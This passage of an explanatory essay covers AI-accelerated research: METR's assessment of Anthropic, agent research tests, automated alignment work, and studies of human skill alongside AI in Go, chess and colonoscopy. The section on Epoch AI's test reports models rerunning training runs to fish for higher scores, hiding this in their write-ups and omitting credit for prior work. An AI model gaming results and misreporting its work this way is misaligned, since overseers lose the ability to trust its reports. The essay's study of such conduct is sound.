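Trying to make every material on GNoME's stable list would be slow but possible. At the A-Lab's pace of 58 targets in 17 days, it would take one laboratory about 310 years, or a hundred laboratories about three. If 63% of the attempts seemed to succeed, as in the corrected A-Lab results, experts would have about 243,000 samples to identify. At one working day per sample, that would take one specialist about 1,100 years. Reliable software for interpreting x-ray patterns would therefore help a great deal, and Leeman and colleagues name it as one of the field's main needs.

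Shortening the list first would take even less effort. A program could remove the compounds of scarce radioactive elements in minutes. Cheetham and Seshadri also suggest building basic chemical knowledge into the software, such as the fact that the rare-earth metals behave very much alike, so that it stops counting each new arrangement of them as a discovery.

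## AI research done by AI

Outside chemists found the A-Lab's mistakes by checking its x-ray data by hand. An AI company needs less outside help to judge a result. If one of its researchers or AI systems proposes a better way to train models, colleagues know enough to assess it, the company has the computers to test it, and a better model brings in money. These firms have about as much absorptive capacity as a firm can have. They also don't have to wait for a journal or a regulator, so AI-generated research should produce benefits sooner in AI than in almost any other field.

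### How much faster is research at Anthropic?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had a team inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR published the findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the team was not unanimous. The estimate covers only tasks with clear instructions and answers that are easy to grade.

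The main published evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. The index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The table gives the figures as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports them.

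| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways to analyse the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it understates the total uncertainty. The wider range comes from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The 1.4 could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, that would also exaggerate the change.

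METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

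In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This could be compatible with a doubling of overall speed. By Amdahl's law, if AI speeds up half of the work twelvefold and doesn't speed up the other half, the whole goes about 1.85 times as fast. But employees voted with emojis, and METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

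METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good and concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. The assumption about the code is a big one, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it. Kwa also discloses that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

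### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Anthropic could redact anything in METR's assessment that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to take much of that finding on trust, although it is one of the most important claims in the assessment.

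METR reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. This makes the redactions matter more, because outside experts might interpret the same numbers differently but can't see them.

The public record is not a good substitute for access to unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of unreleased models make a lasting acceleration seem more likely, and METR could include them only because Anthropic gave it access.

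Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. This is plausible, because Anthropic's rivals have the expertise and computers to use a leaked method quickly, though secrecy is also convenient for a company under scrutiny. The easier a result is for competitors to absorb, the more reason a company has to hide it, and outsiders can't check a hidden result. Drug companies have trade secrets too, but they must show a regulator their trial data before they can sell a drug.

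### Testing a training method

In the basic test of a new training method, researchers inside a company train one copy of a model with the usual method and another with the new one, then give both copies problems that neither has seen. If the second copy scores higher, the new method looks better.

A new AI method that scores higher than an old one may not be better, because scores vary by chance from one training run to the next. Suppose the new method is no better than the old one, and both score 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Someone who runs the new method ten times and reports only the best run will typically report about 53. The new method may also be slower, and a fair comparison would then give the old method the extra time. A good score also doesn't show whether the method works on larger models, whether it damages abilities the benchmark leaves out, or whether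 somebody else invented it first. A company can investigate most of these questions by running more tests, but trying a method on its largest models is expensive.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives the example of SWE-Bench, a set of software tasks on which Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. Every benchmark contains some faulty questions, so differences between scores near the maximum may reveal little about the models. METR says that Anthropic's benchmarks increasingly have this problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Tests of that length take far more work to write and grade than a quiz.

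*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI agents can invent a training method by themselves. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to find a new method that beat a strong existing one. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing on a graphics chip and no internet access. Epoch AI compared each model's improvement with that of SDPO, a method recently invented by humans in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

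On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and excluded improvements that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. The full report (Owen, 2026) puts Fable 5 at 2%, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the score. Fable 5 wrote that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described at length new methods that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Epoch AI's researchers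 found all this because they had the transcripts and checked every result. A busy colleague with only the write-up would probably have believed that the methods worked.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so they seem to have failed as much at absorbing a published method as at inventing a new one.

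This is a single test built around one invention, and companies have since released better models. Owen and Bye say recent models do far better than those from a year earlier.

### Research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) gave agents two research questions without the kind of numerical target Epoch AI's agents had. Each was the central question of a paper that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answer. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if they were reviewing them for the conference.

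They rejected both papers. One, on the personas that language models adopt, scored 2 out of 6. The other, which was supposed to present a way to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for, scored 1.

The agents did the engineering with almost no help. They fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators, most of whom had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but the agents tested them on small sets of artificial or hand-picked examples and dropped them too soon. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in 14 hours, with more than four days left, and then argued that no detector of the kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called that conclusion "a huge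 leap".

The agents could also ask for comments from AI reviewers, who raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. The AI reviews are a hopeful sign for automated checking, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, since both papers were bad.

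Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them. This may be because the agents had no benchmark score to inflate.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is near. But when one experiment was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol, it went wrong in much the same ways. The team could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If the same limits applied in Epoch AI's test, they may help explain Fable 5's poor result there.

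These failures are consistent with METR's estimate, because people at Anthropic still choose most of the questions and can notice when an approach is hopeless, while AI does much of the work in between. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that this could change soon.

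The experiment also shows how much expert time it takes to check open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each required days of work from experts on that exact question. A benchmark, by contrast, can score a thousand training methods using only computing time.

### Safety research

Alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to behave as people intend, is a hard test for automation because a bad safety method can look right for a long time. The failure it was meant to prevent may be rare, or may appear only in models that don't exist yet. By contrast, a company that adopts a bad training method will usually notice when its next model performs poorly.

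*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 that try to train bad habits, such as deceiving or flattering users, out of a model one at a time. Fixes are judged on benchmarks chosen in advance. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. The agents' best methods beat the human ideas, and the results suggest the agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

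This is an impressive result, but the comparison favours the agents because it sets their best methods against ideas that people could try only once. A human researcher would normally look at the first results and try again. A company would also have to repeat the test on each larger model it planned to release, since a fix for one model may not work on another.

Anthropic's Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, which Kirgis and colleagues include in their survey of earlier work, worked on a problem that people may one day face: supervising AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers imitate this situation by having a weak model label training examples, with some mistakes, and training a stronger model on those labels. They then measure how much of the gap between the weak model's score and the strong model's potential score is recovered. If the weak model scores 60 and the strong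 one would score 80 after training on correct answers, a score of 70 means the method recovered half the gap. Several agents worked on this problem in parallel and did better than people who had limited time.

Both trials support the argument that checking alignment research takes people less work than doing it. If agents try a hundred fixes, their supervisors need to test only the best one, by running it several times on new problems. They don't need to have thought of the fix or even understand it. Because the benchmark score determines which fix wins, an agent gains nothing by writing a persuasive report.

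The objection is that this works only where a good benchmark exists. The weak-to-strong experiment is easy to score because the researchers already know the right answers, but nobody would know them in the situation it imitates. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* cites a warning that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, where people with flawed judgment miss their errors. Deciding which dangers to test for is hard to supervise, and so is judging whether the tests together show that a model is safe to release.

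Even a benchmark can miss rare failures. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 failures in a million conversations. It could be higher still if real conversations are harder than the test.

Both sides seem right about different parts of the work. Agents could safely do much of the search for fixes to known problems, provided that someone else chooses the tests and withholds some of them from the agents. This may be happening less often, as Import AI reports that people at leading labs increasingly have AI write the tests and check the code as well as write it. The tests may then miss the same problems that the AI missed when writing the code.

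### Assessors inside the companies

METR's stay at Anthropic was an attempt to provide independent checking where journals can't. The terms had improved since June 2026, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published (METR, 2026). At Anthropic, METR controlled its own conclusions and could disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence.

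In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place in banks. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR. The organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) assessed the argument and found that it relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but based on other evidence, including its own tests.

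In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from July's models were low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

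Anthropic still decides what its assessors see. Midway through METR's stay, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

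Checking capacity is also small. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks to cover one main question at one company. A second team with the same access could test METR's reading of the redacted evidence without revealing anything to Anthropic's competitors. Mowshowitz supports a more forceful version, in which Congress would subpoena the full report.

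## Learning from stronger machines: Go, chess and the clinic

AI has not been speeding up AI research for long enough to show how years of working beside a stronger machine affect people's own abilities, but the board game Go has a longer record. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and by the end of 2017 developers had released other programs that could beat any human. Professionals now train with such programs but must still play tournament games without them.

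### Better moves in Go

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each move, they had a superhuman program called KataGo choose its own move in the same position and estimate how often each of the two would lead to a win. The player's score was

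move quality = 100 − (win rate of KataGo's move − win rate of the player's move)

If KataGo's move wins 55% of the time and the player's wins 52%, the player scores 97.

Scores hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Familiar moves improved by about 0.6 points on average. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so against an opponent who had not improved, the gains would add up to roughly 18 percentage points in the chance of winning.

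Players also became more adventurous. Shin and colleagues found that the first move in each game to create a sequence nobody had played before came earlier once superhuman programs existed. Before then, these new moves scored about 0.6 points lower than familiar ones. Afterwards, the difference was less than 0.1.

Memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of this. About 40% of the players' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved too. Players also made better moves after the 20th, by which point 99% of games no longer follow any known sequence, and just after an opponent departed from KataGo's choice. They seem to have learned something general about which moves are good.

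This is a before-and-after comparison, so something else could have changed in 2016, but AI is by far the most likely cause because the scores had been flat for 66 years. The scores don't show whether players can explain their better moves. An earlier study of Go, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), reports that people's decisions seemed to improve when they could observe the AI's reasoning. Go programs can display an estimated win rate for each candidate move and the moves predicted to follow, so a player who disagrees can try another reply and see what goes wrong.

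### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach chess players ideas that no human yet had. They took the ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for simple weighted sums of these numbers that were higher along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along lines it rejected. They treated each sum as a possible concept and kept it only if it contained information missing from human games and another AI system could learn it from examples.

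The four grandmasters solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts, which were never described to them in words. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The table converts the grandmasters' percentage scores into numbers of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
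|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but one solved only one more puzzle than before. There was no comparison group, so the second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have worked out that the answers tended to be surprising. Nobody tested whether they remembered the ideas a month later or used them in real games. One player found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle and then missed it in a later one on the same concept.

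The players' comments are better evidence that they understood something. In one position, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop, prompting Black to drive it away with a pawn, and then retreats the bishop to a square it could have reached at once. A grandmaster had moved the bishop straight there, but after seeing AlphaZero's calculations, explained that the pawn move spoils one of Black's plans and gives White a target. A beginner would see only a wasted move, so the explanation probably depended on the grandmaster's prior expertise.

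### Doctors working without the AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors using AI found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% for doctors working without it.

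Zhou also assesses a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of how doctors perform without AI. Four centres introduced the software in late 2021 and used it only on some days. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). All 19 doctors were experienced and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

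The fall in the detection rate may have causes other than lost skill. The patients differed between the two periods, seasonal changes could matter, and the study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking. But women made up 62% of patients before and 55% after, and doctors find adenomas more often in men, so that difference should have raised the rate. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, so if they did lose skill, the growths they missed may mostly have been less dangerous ones.

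Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) ran a larger trial in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 millimetres across.

| Phase | Less experienced doctors | Experienced doctors |
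|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 31.9% | 28.3% |
| With AI | 39.5% | 26.7% |
| After AI | 36.3% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After they lost access to it, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain, from 31.9% to 36.3%, nearly disappears after adjusting for which doctors did the examinations.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when their unassisted work got worse, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. People may rely on AI while they have it and recover once they stop using it. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to rely on it, since it didn't help them. The trial can't rule out a real loss, because its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish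 one.

A three-year Japanese study of 53 doctors also found no decline. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in examinations without AI, while weaker ones showed no significant change. Doctors often improve with practice, so AI may not have caused the improvement. Together, these studies suggest that lasting loss of skill is possible but far from established.

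### Experiments on learning with AI

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of AI from differences between people, though most last less than a day. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 585 people practised fraction problems with or without AI and then took a test alone. Those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. An earlier experiment in the same paper gave a similar result.

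*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library than those without access. How much they learned seemed to depend on how they used the AI, but they chose how to use it, so the pattern may reflect differences among the programmers themselves.

The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. The help may have held them back, or slower solvers may have been more likely to ask for it. The study also found that people's scores with AI overstated how well they would do without it.

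Not every experiment finds harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people did a task with or without AI, then did a follow-up exercise without it. Those with less education did modestly better in the follow-up if they had used AI for the first task, and those with more education did no worse.

None of these experiments shows what happens after years of use. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) found that the largest datasets on AI use contain millions of observations but no measure of learning, while experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants.

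### Why the Go players learned

Go and chess players get unusually clear feedback. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) describes how the chess site Lichess lets players review a game with Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. Stockfish shows how much each move helped or hurt and which move would have been best. A doctor who removes a growth can learn from the laboratory what it was, but usually hears nothing about a growth they missed. The AI may point out some of those while it is on, but once it is off, a doctor whose attention has slipped may not realize it.

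Players also have a strong reason to practise, because they can't use the program in a tournament. Someone doing fraction problems for an experiment has much less reason to struggle when the answer is a click away. But the Polish doctors also had to work without AI on some days, so needing a skill may not be enough to maintain it if people can't tell that it is slipping.

The third difference is that players can test the machine's explanations. The grandmaster could check the point of the bishop move by leaving the pawn where it was and playing on. A learner given only the answer to a fraction problem has little to test unless they work through the problem themselves.

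These conditions are a reasonable explanation of the pattern, but nobody has tested them separately, and elite players may be unusually good at learning from anything. A hospital could test one condition by having half of its doctors mark suspicious spots before the software shows its own. Research has no equivalent of the tournament, because people can use AI right up to publication. Tao's rule that authors should be able to give an expert talk on their result would come close, at least if they had to answer questions without AI.

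### How good advice could wear away shared knowledge

A community may end up knowing less even if AI helps each of its members make better decisions. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how this could happen. A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. A doctor who studies a difficult case produces some of both. The doctor is rewarded for treating the patient, while the general lesson mostly benefits other doctors.

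Now an AI system gives good advice about each patient. The doctor has less reason to study the case, and treats this patient at least as well as before. But the general lesson never reaches anyone else. Meanwhile old knowledge goes out of date, as new diseases and treatments appear. In simplified form, the model's equation for general knowledge is

1/X_next = 1/(X + E) + d

where X is the precision of the community's general knowledge, E is what everyone's effort adds to it, and d is how much the world changes before the next period.

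Suppose X is 5 and d is 0.1. Effort must then add 5 units each period to keep X at 5. If AI advice cuts that addition to 2 units, X falls to about 4.1 after one period and eventually to about 3.6. In the full model it falls further, because case-by-case knowledge is less useful without general knowledge, so people put in even less effort.

General knowledge can fall to zero if effort responds strongly enough to its reward. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about 34%. Sufficiently accurate AI makes collapse certain above this threshold, while knowledge shrinks but settles above zero if the elasticity is lower. The model therefore has a best level of AI accuracy, beyond which more accurate advice makes people worse off in the long run. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that regulators could deliberately make the advice less accurate.

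Other assumptions give less alarming results:

- If AI also gets much better at pooling what people learn, general knowledge need not vanish as the advice improves.
- If AI produces new general knowledge itself, some always remains. Acemoglu and colleagues think this is realistic where a computer can check the results, as in games and formal proofs.
- If people can contribute to general knowledge without much effort on their own cases, collapse requires a stronger response to rewards. If the two were completely separate, the mechanism would disappear.

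*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured the crucial elasticity, and that a policy of making AI worse is politically unrealistic. It also mentions a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The model predicts this kind of decline, but the decline doesn't show that programmers know less, since some of the missing questions may have repeated ones already answered.

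Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has no overlapping generations, so it has no grandmothers to pass on what they know. Older experts could slow a decline, but if younger people stop learning, they will have less to pass on when they are old.

I think the model fits doctors and programmers better than scientists, because scientists earn credit for adding to general knowledge. It also treats new knowledge as usable by everybody, which isn't true of an AI-generated proof that nobody has understood.

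### Illusions of understanding

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, worry that scientists may understand less without noticing. They describe four roles that scientists imagine for AI: summarising the literature and suggesting hypotheses, standing in for human participants or other sources of data, analysing data too complex for people, and judging papers. In each role, scientists might trust AI to overcome their limits and come to overestimate their understanding.

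Messeri and Crockett describe three illusions. Scientists may think they can explain something when they have only read a convincing account of it. They may think they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those AI tools can test. And they may think AI has no point of view, although it reflects its data and developers. If a whole field shares these illusions, it could settle on a narrow set of questions and methods without noticing. Messeri and Crockett don't claim this always happens, and their paper is an argument about risks, so it can't show how common the illusions are.

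Go is some evidence against the worry that learning from AI narrows what people try. The first new move in professional games came earlier after players began learning from AI. If they had all copied the same few AI openings, it would have come later, because those sequences would soon have stopped being new. But in Go everyone agrees on what counts as winning, which is rarely true of research.

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a simulation to examine when AI would make a field too uniform. Each simulated research team makes a series of yes-or-no choices, and the value of one choice can depend on others. For example, the best software for predicting a drug's effects may depend on which animals the team will test the drug on. Teams can change a choice within their expertise, copy a more successful neighbour or ask an AI, which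 can advise only on the computational choices.

An AI that gave everyone the same advice helped only when the computational choices were fairly independent of a team's other choices and teams used it in moderation. Otherwise, teams settled too early on similar, mediocre strategies. Choosing at random among several good recommendations helped only under similar conditions. Advice tailored to each team's other choices helped under a much wider range of conditions. In practice, a team would have to tell the AI about those choices, and scientists leave much of what they know about their own methods unwritten.

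*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) responds to a related worry, that AI systems can't give genuine reasons for their conclusions. It points out that human scientists can't reliably report how they reached theirs either, and proposes using groups of different AI models whose disagreements would expose hidden assumptions. Those disagreements could help people find the weak points in a result, but only if the models have different blind spots, as with AI reviewers.
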